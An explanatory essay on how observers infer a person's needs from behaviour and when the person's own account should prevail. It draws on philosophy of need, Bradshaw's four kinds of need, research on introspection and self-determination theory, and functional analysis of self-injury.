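# Who knows what a person needs: when an observer's judgement conflicts with the person's own experience

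## What is a need, and what does it mean to say that someone is meeting one?

A need is something a person must have to avoid harm. People often judge what someone else needs, and whether that person is getting it, from what they see the person do. Doctors and social workers do this as part of their job, relatives do it without being asked, and AI systems now do it from what people type. If the person disagrees, it is not obvious who is right, because each side has information the other lacks.

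Suppose Ruth messages her friends every day. Her brother sees her on her phone most evenings and concludes that she is meeting her need for company, but Ruth says she is lonely.

The brother here is the observer, meaning anyone or anything that judges another person's needs from outside, including a professional, an institution or an AI system. His conclusion is an attribution, meaning a claim that a person has a need or is meeting one. Ruth's own account is what she says or believes about her needs. Whether the attribution and the own account contradict each other, as they appear to, depends on what "need" and "meeting" mean.

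### Needs, wants and satisfiers

A need, unlike a want, is not a state of mind, since trees have needs without having minds. A person short of vitamin D, an example from McLeod's *Knowledge of Need* (2011), can develop rickets without wanting the vitamin or having heard of it. People also want many things they could do without. The philosopher David Wiggins, who had worked as a civil servant on colonial welfare schemes, recalled that everyone in the office "knew a need from a mere desire", but added in *An Idea we Cannot do Without* (2006) that he later found he could not take the distinction for granted in public policy.

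One reason for doubt is that the list of supposed needs keeps growing. Refrigerators, central heating and internet access were once luxuries, and many people now speak of needing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* records the suspicion that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect will be satisfied. Part of the answer is to separate a need from its satisfier, the particular thing or activity that meets it. A refrigerator is a new satisfier for the old need for unspoiled food. Satisfiers also vary between people who share a need. One person gets recreation from listening to music, while another gets it only from mountain walking.

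Everyday speech blurs the difference between a need and its satisfier, since "my needs" can mean either the needing or the things needed. In Ruth's case, company is the need and the messages are a possible satisfier, as a weekly lunch or a talkative colleague would be. She could have enough company without sending any messages, or too little even if she messaged all day.

A need is met when the person has enough of what they need to prevent the harm, and otherwise it is unmet. The person has the need either way. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, points out that if needing something always implied lacking it, nobody could ever have what they need. Being "in need" does imply a lack. So when the brother says that Ruth is meeting her need for company, he implies that she has the need but denies that she is in need of company.

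Two further distinctions affect what he could observe. An absolute need holds whatever anyone's goals are, like a plant's need for sunlight, while a goal-relative need exists only while someone has the goal. Someone who wants to play an instrument needs to practise, but no longer does after giving up that ambition. A dispositional need is one that a person must satisfy every so often, such as the need for sleep, which people have even just after a good night's rest. The need is occurrent when the person must satisfy it now or suffer for it, which is how McLeod describes his own need for sleep after successive nights on buses. People presumably need company periodically, as they need sleep, rather than constantly, as they need air, so a single quiet or busy day does not show whether Ruth's need is met.

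### Harm, and the question "what for?"

Philosophers often explain absolute needs in terms of harm. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in 1958 that to say an organism needs a certain environment is to say "it won't flourish unless it has it". Joel Feinberg held that a person needs a thing if she will come to harm without it. Wiggins added that the link between lacking the thing and being harmed must be necessary. As Colton reconstructs Wiggins's view, a person needs something if she has it in every realistically possible future in which she escapes harm.

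The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1965 that talk of need always conceals a purpose. Whenever someone says that a thing is needed, he argued, it makes sense to ask what for. "Mary needs a hat" is incomplete until somebody adds a purpose, such as "to avoid sunburn". If every claim of need has this form, its force comes entirely from the purpose, and an argument about needs is an argument about which purposes are worth serving.

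Wiggins replied that "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, a person can need something for any purpose. In the other sense, the purpose is part of the word's meaning, and it is to avoid harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a baby who needs its diaper changed. Anyone who knows what a baby is would learn nothing by asking what the baby needs this for.

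Not everyone accepts that there are two senses. Brandon, in *The Philosophy of Need*, defends a view close to Barry's, that a need is always for some purpose. When a speaker doesn't state the purpose, hearers assume it is survival or the avoidance of harm, because those are the only purposes they can guess without knowing the person. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, argues that "needs", like "must", has a single meaning. Both words are used to say what some standard requires, and the standard changes with the context. "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" involve different standards, but "needs" means the same thing in both.

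In a dispute like Ruth's, whether the purpose of a need has to be somebody's goal matters more than how many senses of "need" there are. If Ruth needs company only as a means to a goal she has chosen, she can end the need by giving up the goal, and her brother would have to ask her whether she has. In *Two Philosophies of Needs*, McLeod (2015) gives a seemingly decisive reason to think that some needs don't depend on anyone's goals. Plants have no goals, yet they are harmed by a lack of light, and would be even if no gardener cared. Barry can still be right that every need is a need for something, because that something can be an outcome, such as survival, that nobody is aiming at. If company is a need in this sense, Ruth cannot decide not to need it, and both she and her brother can be mistaken about whether she does. Whether that would ever entitle him to overrule her is a separate question.

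The harm definition leaves open how much harm counts. Some writers set the line at survival. David Miller sets it at a minimally decent life in the society the person belongs to, and Anscombe's wording suggests flourishing. Fletcher tests the lower thresholds with an imaginary man, Felipe, whose life is going very well until he falls ill. Without a transplant, he would have long periods of moderate pain and give up many of his projects, but he would survive and still be able to run his own life. A survival standard implies that Felipe does not need the transplant, which is hard to believe. Colton puts the line roughly where people would ordinarily say that a life is going well. Colton's everyday evidence is that we ask what friends lack when we hear that they are not quite doing well, but not when we hear that they are doing well.

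Suppose Ruth eats, works and sleeps normally but is miserable most evenings. Her need for company is met by the survival standard but probably not by Colton's. She and her brother could agree on every fact about her life and still disagree about whether the need is met, because he is using a lower standard. Brandon advises stating the purpose explicitly, and this advice does not depend on his theory of meaning.

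Colton also replaces Wiggins's formula with a comparison between a person's life with something and her life without it. She needs it if, without it, her life would be worse and below the satisfactory line for some period, and also worse on the whole. The second condition rules out, for example, a need to skip a dentist appointment, since skipping it would make tomorrow more pleasant but the following months worse.

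The change makes a difference where several satisfiers would do. Imagine someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. A campfire would save her, and so would warm clothes or a dune buggy. She could escape harm without any particular one of these, so on Wiggins's formula she needs only something that will keep her warm or take her to safety. On Colton's comparison, she needs each of them, since nothing else is at hand. The two views are closer than they look once we separate needs from satisfiers, because Wiggins's formula identifies the need and Colton's can also identify whichever satisfier is within reach. If Ruth has no other company, then on Colton's account she may need the messages themselves, however poor a substitute they are.

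### Four claims in one sentence

"She is meeting her need for company" contains four claims: that Ruth has the need, that her behaviour is aimed at meeting it, that the behaviour does meet it, and that she experiences it as met. Different evidence is relevant to each claim. The brother might protest that he never meant the fourth, though most people who heard him would assume he did.

The claim that Ruth needs company is mostly a claim about human beings in general. Lists of basic needs usually include company in some form. David Braybrooke's includes companionship, which he counts among the things people must have to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers. Len Doyal and Ian Gough list "significant primary relationships". Such lists are little help in working out how much company Ruth in particular needs. The useful evidence for that is how she fared at times when she saw few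 people.

Evidence about what the messages aim at would come from their content and timing, and from what Ruth does when circumstances change, such as whether she writes less in a week when friends are staying with her or gives up when nobody answers. If "aims" means her intention, her word counts for a lot. It can also mean the result that keeps the behaviour going, which psychologists call the function of the behaviour, and then a record of what follows each message may be better evidence than her word. The brother has only seen her holding a phone, so he has neither her word nor such a record.

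Whether the messages supply company is a question about cause and effect, and the natural test is to compare how Ruth does with and without them. The messages could help Ruth without meeting her need. They might relieve her isolation but not enough to prevent the harm, just as a painkiller can take away most of a bad pain and still leave the patient in a poor state.

For the claim that she experiences the need as supplied, the main evidence is her self-report, meaning her answers to questions about her own state. Her brother can look for other signs, such as low spirits after a call, but he would be using them to guess at something she can simply tell him, provided she is willing to. (Whether a person can feel a need itself, or only feelings such as loneliness that point to one, is in dispute.)

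"I am lonely" directly contradicts only this last claim. Ruth may accept or reject the other three, depending on the rest of her account.

| Ruth's account | She has the need | The messages aim at it | They supply it | She experiences it as supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I write for company and it helps, but I'm still lonely." | Agrees | Agrees | In part | Denies |
| "I write to arrange our mother's care. I'm lonely." | Agrees | Denies | Denies | Denies |
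| "I write for company and get plenty of it. I'm lonely anyway." | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Denies |
| "I could go a month without seeing anyone. I write to be polite." | Denies | Denies | Does not arise | Does not arise |

If the messages help Ruth but fall short, her brother has understood her correctly but overestimated how much they help. If they are about their mother's care, he has completely misread the behaviour, but he is still right that she needs company. If Ruth could go a month without seeing anyone and not be lonely, she disagrees with him about whether she needs company, or at least about how much she needs.

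The Ruth who has plenty of company and is lonely anyway is the hardest case to classify. A person's vitamin D level is adequate or inadequate regardless of how they feel. Company is different if loneliness is one of the harms it is supposed to prevent. Ruth's loneliness then counts as evidence that the need is unmet, and her brother can't dismiss it as a mere feeling about a need that the messages have already met. He could still argue that she lacks something other than company, perhaps one close friend instead of nine acquaintances, but he would then be attributing a different need to her and would need separate evidence for it.

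### Bradshaw's four kinds of need

Social services have to count needs across whole populations, usually without the prices that economists use to measure demand. In *Taxonomy of social need*, Bradshaw (1972) found that administrators and researchers used four different definitions of need. He applied each one to the same example, a local authority that wants to know how many of its elderly residents need public housing.

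*Normative need* is what an expert or an official standard defines as need. The authority might decide that old people are in need if their homes are overcrowded or lack basic amenities, and then estimate their number with a sample survey.

*Felt need* is what people think they need, and Bradshaw equates it with want. Researchers can use the same survey to ask residents whether they are satisfied with their housing and whether they would like to move. Their answers will depend partly on whether they know of any alternative and on how much they dread moving.

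*Expressed need* is felt need turned into a demand for a service, and the housing authority can measure it by its waiting list. Bradshaw calls the list the easiest measure to obtain and the most inadequate. Some people on it have found a home but never withdrew their application, and the rules may exclude others, such as owner-occupiers or people who refused a first offer.

*Comparative need* is judged by looking at who already receives the service. If people with certain characteristics have public housing, someone with the same characteristics who doesn't have it is in need. In this example, comparative need will probably resemble normative need, because the authority chose its tenants by its own standards.

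A person can be in need by some of these definitions and not by others. An old woman in an overcrowded flat who wants to move, never applied, and resembles existing tenants is in need by every definition except the expressed one. The four definitions allow sixteen combinations of yes and no, but Bradshaw counts only twelve. He leaves out the four in which someone demands a service without feeling a need for it, because he thinks nobody does this. But his own waiting list includes people who have already solved their housing problem, which suggests that some people do. Ruth's brother makes a similar assumption when he infers what she must feel from what she does.

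Each of the four definitions is a way of deciding whom to count as in need, and each can miss people who will come to harm, so none is equivalent to the harm definition. The expert's standard also depends on values. Following the writer Ronald Walton, Bradshaw treats "X is in need" as a value judgement: X is in a certain state, that state is incompatible with the society's values, and so it ought to change. He leaves it to policymakers to decide which combinations of the four amount to "real need", meaning need that it is appropriate to try to meet.

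Ruth would probably count as in need by only one definition, that of felt need. She has not asked any service for help, and she would easily meet a standard based on frequency of contact. She has no comparative need either, unless people like her already receive something such as a befriending visitor. Bradshaw's tentative example of this combination is loneliness, "or the need for love/company", which he places among the felt needs outside the remit of the social services. Yet earlier in the same essay he cites a researcher's measure of social isolation as an example of a normative standard. An expert standard for isolation therefore already existed in 1972, and a person could meet it and still be lonely.

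## What does a person know about their own needs?

Bradshaw's term "felt need" suggests that people can find out what they need by attending to how they feel. If so, Ruth can tell whether she needs company in a way that her brother can't. McLeod argues that nobody feels a need. In his view, people learn about their own needs in the same two ways they learn about anyone else's, by inference and by being told.

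### Can a person feel a need?

Several philosophers have said that people can feel their needs. Alan White wrote that a person can feel a need for food, warmth or love, just as they can feel a desire for them. D. W. Stampe's example is a man growing faint for lack of oxygen, who "may be said to feel that need".

McLeod found no argument in the literature for the view that people can feel their needs, so he constructed three and rejected them all. The first is that people can feel needs because needs are mental states, but needs are not mental states. The second is that people talk of feeling needs, but people often speak loosely. The third, a political argument, is that if patients can feel what they need, they are the best judges of it, and nobody can use the idea of need to overrule them. McLeod replies that this explains why someone might want the view to be true, but is no reason to believe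 it.

His own argument begins with a man called Al, who sees a pub on a long country walk and says "I need a drink". Al may well be right, but his thirst, his urge to drink, his belief that he needs a drink and his need for one are four different things, and he could have some without the others. Someone with a stomach injury may be short of water and have a strong urge to drink, but need to avoid drinking.

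McLeod then compares two inferences:

- Al is feeling pain, therefore Al is in pain.
- Al is feeling thirsty, therefore Al needs a drink.

The inference about pain is valid because Al can't feel pain without being in pain, but the inference about thirst is invalid. If Al is taking a medicine that causes thirst as a side effect, he can feel very thirsty when he has had plenty of water. If he knows about the side effect, he may not even believe that he needs a drink. Changing the premise to "Al is feeling in need of a drink" doesn't help. If that only means that he is thirsty, the inference fails for the same reason. If it means that he feels the need itself, McLeod denies that the premise could be true.

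The medicine example does not prove this denial. Someone fooled by a hologram of a chair can still see real chairs, and Al might likewise feel a real need on days without the medicine. McLeod accepts this, and argues instead that a need is the wrong kind of thing to feel. "Al needs water" means that he would be harmed if he went without it. That is a claim about what would happen, like the claim that salt dissolves in water, and a feeling of thirst does not contain that information.

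Stampe could answer that feeling an effect of a need counts as feeling the need, just as hearing an engine counts as hearing a car. This dispute is partly about the word "feel". McLeod could concede the point, because his account of how people know their needs requires only that they do not feel *that* they are in need.

### Signs and symptoms

McLeod compares needs to medical conditions, where doctors observe signs and patients report symptoms. Al's thirst is a sign to him that he needs water, and it becomes a symptom for somebody else when he mentions it. He may infer from his thirst that he needs water unless he has a reason to distrust the feeling, such as knowing about the medicine.

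Some feelings are more informative than others. Thirst points to the kind of thing that would help, but a recurrent pain in the knee shows only that something is wrong there, and the sufferer might need painkillers, surgery or exercises. People can therefore know that they are suffering without knowing what would end it.

Sometimes the inference is so familiar that the person no longer makes it. Bea, another of McLeod's characters, knows that she needs oxygen as soon as she feels short of breath. But she knows this only because she, or someone who taught her, once worked out what the breathlessness meant. People learn this sort of thing by observing many cases. Roses wither without water, for example, and the best explanation is that they cannot flourish without it. Ruth could not discover what human beings cannot do without by examining her own feelings on one lonely evening.

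On this account Ruth and her brother have the same kinds of source, but she has better evidence about some things because she has the feeling and he has to rely on her report of it. McLeod accepts that when people say what they need in everyday life, they normally know better than the listener. They lose this advantage when a need produces no feeling, or when interpreting the feeling takes expertise. A doctor can tell patients that they need dialysis when they had no idea. A person can even believe he must avoid something that someone else knows he needs.

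### Why loneliness differs from thirst

McLeod restricts his argument to needs that people have as living things, such as water and vitamin D. He doesn't deny psychological needs, but he doesn't examine them. His account fits them less well, because loneliness may itself be one of the harms of lacking company, whereas thirst is only a sign that a person lacks water.

Some psychologists include the feeling in their definition of a frustrated need. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, define frustration of the need for "relatedness", or closeness to other people, as an experience of exclusion and loneliness. On that definition, "Ruth feels lonely, therefore her need is frustrated" is much closer to the inference about pain than to the one about thirst.

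A counterpart to Al's medicine shows that this definition leaves out the cause of the loneliness. If Ruth often saw several close friends but started taking a drug that causes loneliness, her loneliness would be real, and she would know about it without inferring it. More company would not help her, though stopping the drug would. Her brother would be wrong to conclude from the definition that she needed to see more people. Even without a drug, she might be lonely because she sees too few people, isn't close to the ones she sees, or is depressed.

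McLeod's conclusion therefore needs a qualification. Ruth can know directly that she is suffering one of the harms that a lack of company causes, whereas Al cannot know the harms of dehydration in this way. But she still has to infer that a lack of company is the cause. And if isolation also harms people in ways they don't notice, she couldn't conclude that her need was met just because she didn't feel lonely.

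### Authority over beliefs and desires

Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the special standing people have when they report their own states of mind. It might seem to give Ruth the last word about her needs too. In *Knowing One's Own Desires*, Webber (2016) sets out Richard Moran's influential account of this authority and argues that the account does not work for desires.

Moran describes two ways people can find out what they believe. They can draw conclusions from their own words and actions, but other people can do that too, sometimes better. Or they can make up their minds. If someone asks Ruth whether she believes the library opens on Sundays, she thinks about the library, not about herself, and whatever she concludes is what she believes. Her brother cannot discover her belief this way, because thinking about the library would only settle his own. Ruth's authority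 about her belief comes from forming it, not from having a better view of it.

Desires follow judgements less closely. In one of Webber's examples, someone decides that it would be good to cycle to work but still wants to drive. So people cannot find out what they want by asking what would be good. They might instead ask what attracts them, but to answer they must already know some of their desires. For instance, someone wondering whether they want a new job has to know how much they mind the commute.

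If people could learn what they need only by watching their own behaviour, they would have no special authority about it, since others can watch it too. They could also easily misread it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, Daniel decides to drown his cats to prove that he is not sentimental, but finds at the river that he can't do it. He had plenty of evidence from how he treated the cats, but had not realised how much he wanted to keep caring for them.

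Webber instead proposes, following Sartre, that desires affect how things seem. A glass of water looks inviting to a thirsty person, and an alarm clock sounds like a demand to someone who wants to be at work on time. People can find out what they want by noticing how things seem to them, which nobody else can observe directly.

Neither account gives people the same authority over their needs. Ruth cannot make herself need company by concluding that she does. She may find the thought of an evening with friends inviting, but that doesn't settle how she would fare without such evenings. Webber himself says this kind of reflection can reveal hunger, thirst and tiredness, but generally not the details of a person's health.

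Ruth is the authority on her own goals, and some of her needs depend on those. In the dispute with her brother, she is also the authority on whether she wants company, whether she feels lonely, and what she intends when she sends a message. But whether the messages make her less lonely is a question about cause and effect, and people are often bad at answering such questions about themselves.

### Explaining one's own behaviour

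The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what looked like a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. In a similar survey with four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to prefer the item on the right. Nobody in either survey mentioned position as a reason, and almost everybody denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it.

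In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning a pair like "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. But these reports did not match the actual effects. For some words, nobody reported an influence, and for others, far more students reported one than the pairs could have affected.

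People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moved the readers said they were, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common assumptions about what makes a story moving. If that is right, people often explain their own reactions as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly cause them.

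The example closest to a judgement of need is about sleep. Nisbett and a colleague, Michael Storms, interviewed people with insomnia, who tended to blame stress or anxiety and overlooked smaller causes such as an overheated bedroom or exercise just before bed. Someone who makes this mistake will probably also be wrong about what they need in order to sleep.

These results support observers less than they may seem to. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, but their own predictions about what would influence the participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They detected the errors by comparing groups of people in different conditions. Ruth's brother has made no such comparison, so he has no better basis than Ruth for saying what the messages do for her.

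Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In some experiments, the reason a participant gave might have mattered more than the factor under study. They did not claim people could never report the causes of their behaviour accurately.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes further, arguing that the review of earlier research was selective and that the new data do not hold up once demand characteristics, the cues that suggest to participants what an experimenter expects, are considered. It also denies that agreement between participants and outsiders shows that participants lack inside knowledge. This is a reasonable objection to the conclusion about *Rabbit, Run*, since one person can know an answer that another guesses correctly, but it does not explain why the readers' answer was wrong.

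A more recent criticism, made in *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), is that many readers of the stocking experiment have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper might accurately report comparing the texture of two pairs without knowing that their position had affected the comparison. This distinction may defend introspection, but it gives Ruth little help, because she needs to know whether the messages make her less lonely, which is a question about causes.

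Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their current sensations and what they are attending to, and that they know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. People also know their own histories. A man who has always hated strangers slapping him on the back can explain a reaction that puzzles everyone else. Ruth may remember how she felt during earlier periods when she saw few people, which her brother cannot learn from seeing her with her phone.

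### Mistakes about feelings

In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire tested whether people know their own personalities better than others do. Her 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers also rated each of them. She compared the ratings with the participants' results on behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, while their friends were better judges of traits to do with intellect. For traits such as talkativeness, all the raters did about equally well.

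Vazire's explanation was that anxiety is hard to see from outside, while people's wish to think well of themselves distorts their view of their own intelligence. Loneliness is also hard to see, which suggests that Ruth is a better judge of it than her brother. But some people are ashamed of being lonely, so they may have a motive to deny it, even to themselves. Vazire studied traits, not needs, so her results are only a rough guide here.

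The philosopher Daniel Haybron argued in 2007 that people can be wrong even about how they feel at the moment. He compared some moods to the whine of a faulty refrigerator. People who live with the noise stop noticing it, and when it stops they may realise how unpleasant it was. Constant low-level anxiety or stress could go unnoticed in the same way, because people get used to it and because, unlike most pains, it has no definite location. Haybron also doubted that people remember past moods well, which would make Ruth's memories of earlier quiet periods less reliable.

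This argument gives reasons to expect such mistakes, but does not show how common they are. A person can easily overlook a faint and constant mood, but is much less likely to imagine a strong one, so "I'm fine" is easier to doubt than "I'm lonely". If Ruth had said that she was fine, her brother might reasonably have wondered whether she had grown used to being lonely. He would still have needed evidence, such as a marked change in her mood after a weekend with friends.

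### Do people benefit from meeting needs they don't value?

Ruth might say that she doesn't care much about company. Whether this is a reason to think she doesn't need it depends partly on whether people benefit only from what they value. Psychologists who regard needs as products of culture tend to think that people do, or at least that they benefit most from what they value.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory predicts that people benefit from having three basic psychological needs met, whether or not they value them. According to the theory, everyone has these needs: relatedness, competence (the experience of being effective), and autonomy (the experience of acting willingly and not under pressure). Autonomy in this sense differs from independence, since a person can willingly rely on others.

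Chen and colleagues, who include Deci and Ryan, tested this prediction in two studies. The reasoning behind both can be put in a simplified equation:

well-being = a + b × satisfaction + c × value + d × (satisfaction × value)

Here b is the strength of the link between satisfying a need and well-being for someone who places average value on that need, if the scores are measured from their averages. The number d is how much that link changes with the value a person places on the need. It should be positive if people benefit more from satisfying needs they value, and zero if value makes no difference to the benefit.

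In the first study, 324 students in China and 359 in Belgium rated how far each need was satisfied and how important it was to them, and answered questions about self-esteem and depression. The estimates of d for autonomy, relatedness and competence ranged from -0.02 to 0.05, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Satisfaction of autonomy and competence each predicted well-being when the researchers controlled for the other needs. Satisfaction of relatedness did not, although students who felt closer to others tended to have higher self-esteem and fewer depressive symptoms.

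The second study drew on 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. The researchers used about half of the sample to develop a new questionnaire and the other 526 students to test the main predictions. This time relatedness made a separate contribution. Students who felt closer to others reported more vitality and satisfaction with life, and those who felt excluded or distant reported more depressive symptoms. These links did not differ significantly between the four countries.

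This study measured desire instead of importance by asking students how much they would like certain changes in their lives, such as feeling more liked and accepted by the people they cared about. Desire made no significant difference to the links between the needs and well-being or depression.

These findings are weaker evidence than they seem about people who don't value a need. In the first study, the average importance ratings for the three needs ranged from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5, which means few students can have been indifferent to any of them. The second study had more low scores for desire, but its question was about wanting *more* closeness or freedom. A student with several close friends could have given a low answer and still valued friendship highly. However, Chen and colleagues cite earlier research by Mauricio Carvallo and Shira Gabriel, which found that people who avoid close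 relationships and regard them as unimportant also benefited from relatedness.

Students who felt closer to others tended to rate closeness as more important, with a correlation of 0.53. Those who felt excluded tended to want more closeness, but the correlation was only 0.27. Wanting more closeness is therefore weak evidence of lacking it. Chen and colleagues add that people whose need for closeness is frustrated for a long time may come to value closeness less. If so, someone may say "I don't care about company" because they have gone without it for years.

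A larger limitation is that the students supplied all the data themselves, at a single time. The results cannot show whether closeness improves well-being, happier people feel closer to others, or a good mood raises both sets of answers. Chen and colleagues cite two related studies that avoid part of this problem. One linked the frustration of needs to a physiological marker of distress, and the other linked it to increases in bulimic symptoms over six months.

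Relying on self-report also limits what the studies can show about disagreements like Ruth's. The questionnaire measures whether people feel close to others, not how much company they have. Someone who sees friends every day but feels distant from them gets a low score for relatedness, whatever an observer would say. The studies can therefore test whether people are wrong to think that a need doesn't matter to them, but not whether they are wrong about how well it is being met, because their own answers are the only measure of that.

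## How do observers infer a need from behaviour?

Psychologists and counsellors have more careful ways of inferring needs from behaviour than Ruth's brother, who watched her and drew a conclusion. Behaviour analysts change what happens after a behaviour and see whether the person does it more or less. Researchers on motivation ask people to make up stories and count the themes. Practitioners of Nonviolent Communication, a method for handling conflict, guess the need behind an act and ask the person whether they are right. These methods differ most in how easily an observer could find out that he was wrong.

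### Changing what follows a behaviour

Some people with developmental disabilities hit their heads or bite their hands, and many of them cannot say why. In 1982 the psychologist Brian Iwata and colleagues published an experiment for finding out, which the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* reprinted in 1994. Behaviour analysts call it a functional analysis, because it looks for the function of the behaviour. The person goes through many short sessions, and each session follows one of four sets of rules:

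- *Attention.* An adult ignores the person, but shows concern or disapproval whenever they hurt themselves.
- *Demand.* The adult sets tasks, but stops for 30 seconds whenever the person hurts themselves.
- *Alone.* Nobody else is in the room and there is nothing to play with.
- *Play.* The adult provides toys and regular attention, sets no tasks, and does not react to self-injury.

Play is the comparison condition because the person already has attention and no tasks to escape. If someone hurts themselves more when given tasks than in play, escape from tasks is probably keeping the behaviour going. If they do it often when alone, the sensation itself may be the reason, and other people's reactions probably are not. Many analysts now add a condition in which the person gets a toy or food after the behaviour.

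An invented example shows the reasoning. Leo hits his head, and an analyst counts his hits per minute in three sessions of each kind.

| Condition | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Demand | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Play | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Leo hits himself almost fourteen times as often in demand sessions as in play sessions, and even his lowest rate in a demand session is far above his rate in any other kind of session. This suggests that he does it to escape tasks. But perhaps tasks simply upset him, and he would hit himself just as much if it never brought a break.

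To find out, the analyst keeps the tasks but stops giving Leo a break when he hits. Instead, he gets a break by handing over a card. Suppose the rate of hitting falls to 0.4, climbs back to 3.9 when the analyst restores the old rule, and falls again when the card once more brings breaks. Leo had tasks and breaks throughout, so the tasks alone do not explain the hitting. If the rate had stayed near 4 for many sessions after hitting stopped bringing breaks, the analyst would have had to give up the escape explanation, or at least add to it.

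*Cortisol as a Biomarker for Stress* describes this sequence with two participants, Horace and Boris, whose destructive behaviour had produced a break and time with an iPad. The therapists stopped rewarding the behaviour and rewarded requests instead, then returned to the original rule. *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction* recounts an evaluation of 21 cases by Hagopian and colleagues. In 11 of them, therapists taught requests while the problem behaviour still produced the same result. The behaviour rose by 17.4% on average, so having another way to get the result was not enough to make people give up the old one.

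*The functions of self-injurious behavior* (Iwata and colleagues, 1994) summarises 11 years of functional analyses of 152 people with developmental disabilities, who spent an average of six and a half hours in test sessions. Escape from tasks or other unpleasant things kept the self-injury going in 38.1% of cases. Attention, food or objects did so in 26.3%, and the sensation it produced did so in 25.7%. Another 5.3% had more than one function, and 4.6% showed no pattern that the researchers could interpret. An observer who assumed that these people hurt themselves for attention would usually have been wrong.

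Later functional analyses have not always identified a single function. Melanson and Fahmie (2023), in *Functional analysis of problem behavior*, reviewed 1,333 analyses from the previous decade and found multiple functions more often than earlier reviews had. In *Preliminary Data on Behavioral Profiles of Youth with Neurodevelopmental Disorders and Trauma*, the analyses were inconclusive for 6 of 21 young people, often because the young people hardly showed the behaviour during the sessions. Analysts also have to judge the results from a graph, and *Generalized Linear Mixed Effects Modeling (GLMM) of Functional Analysis Graphical Construction Elements* suggests that qualified analysts do this inconsistently. In *Further Progress Toward Automating Functional Analysis Interpretation* (2023), a computer script that applies fixed criteria agreed with experienced raters 89% of the time.

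The sensory category needs particular caution, because analysts can reach it by elimination. Iwata and colleagues counted behaviour that was frequent in every condition as a clear result, but such behaviour might have several functions at once. A better test is to remove the sensation. A child who flicks a light switch to see the light should lose interest when someone takes out the bulb, while a child who does it for the click should carry on.

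Functional analyses take time and training, so clinicians often just watch the person and record what happens before and after the behaviour. *A systematic review of the correspondence between descriptive assessment and functional analysis* (Contreras, Tate and colleagues, 2023) covered 48 studies that used both methods. Watching exactly matched the functional analysis in only 50% of comparisons, and it was better at ruling functions out than at identifying them. One likely reason is that what usually follows a behaviour may not be what keeps it going. Most adults react when a child hits his head, whether or not he does it for the reaction. Ruth's brother kept no record at all, so his judgement is unlikely to be more accurate.

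People who know someone well can also disagree about why he does something. Zhou, McAdam and colleagues (2021), in *Shining a Light on the Challenging Behaviors of Adolescents with Comorbid Diagnoses*, studied a 15-year-old they call Danny, who attacked people and broke things. In interviews, staff answers suggested that he did this for escape and attention, but their answers to a questionnaire suggested escape and getting things he liked. Danny's own answers to a simplified version suggested attention. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had given this questionnaire to the people whose behaviour it was about. Only two of their four participants gave usable answers.

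They then showed Danny pairs of pictures and asked him to choose. He picked music, basketball and similar things 78.5% of the time, attention 54.8%, and escape from demands 18.1%. Zhou and colleagues propose the picture test as an alternative way to identify functions. The results cast some doubt on escape, which staff had named twice. But the test measures what Danny likes, and he might like basketball without ever hitting anyone to get it. Nobody tested this by changing what followed the hitting.

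Even a well-tested function does not establish a need. The experiment with Leo shows that breaks keep his hitting going, but not that he would be harmed without them. He might need easier work or treatment for a headache, or he might just prefer to do something else. Of the four kinds of claim made about Ruth, a functional analysis supports the one about what the behaviour aims at, if "aims" refers to the behaviour's function and not to the person's intention.

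### Counting themes in stories

Ruth's messages are hard to study this way because an experimenter cannot easily control how her friends reply. Other researchers look for motives in what people imagine. In the 1930s, the American psychologist Henry Murray asked people to tell stories about ambiguous pictures, expecting their needs to shape the stories. In 1953, David McClelland and colleagues published a scored measure of the motive to achieve, based on this method. They believed that asking people about their motives would not work because people cannot observe them directly.

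*Implicit Motives and Men's Perceived Constraint in Fatherhood* describes a typical version, in which people see six pictures for ten seconds each and have four minutes to write a story about each. Scorers then look for particular themes in the stories. Suppose Ruth sees a couple by a river and writes that they are happy to be together again after a year apart. Her story would count towards affiliation, the motive for friendly relations with others. If she wrote that the man was talking the woman into selling her house, it would count towards power, the motive for having an influence on people. Scorers need training, and the two in *Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors* had reached more than 85% agreement.

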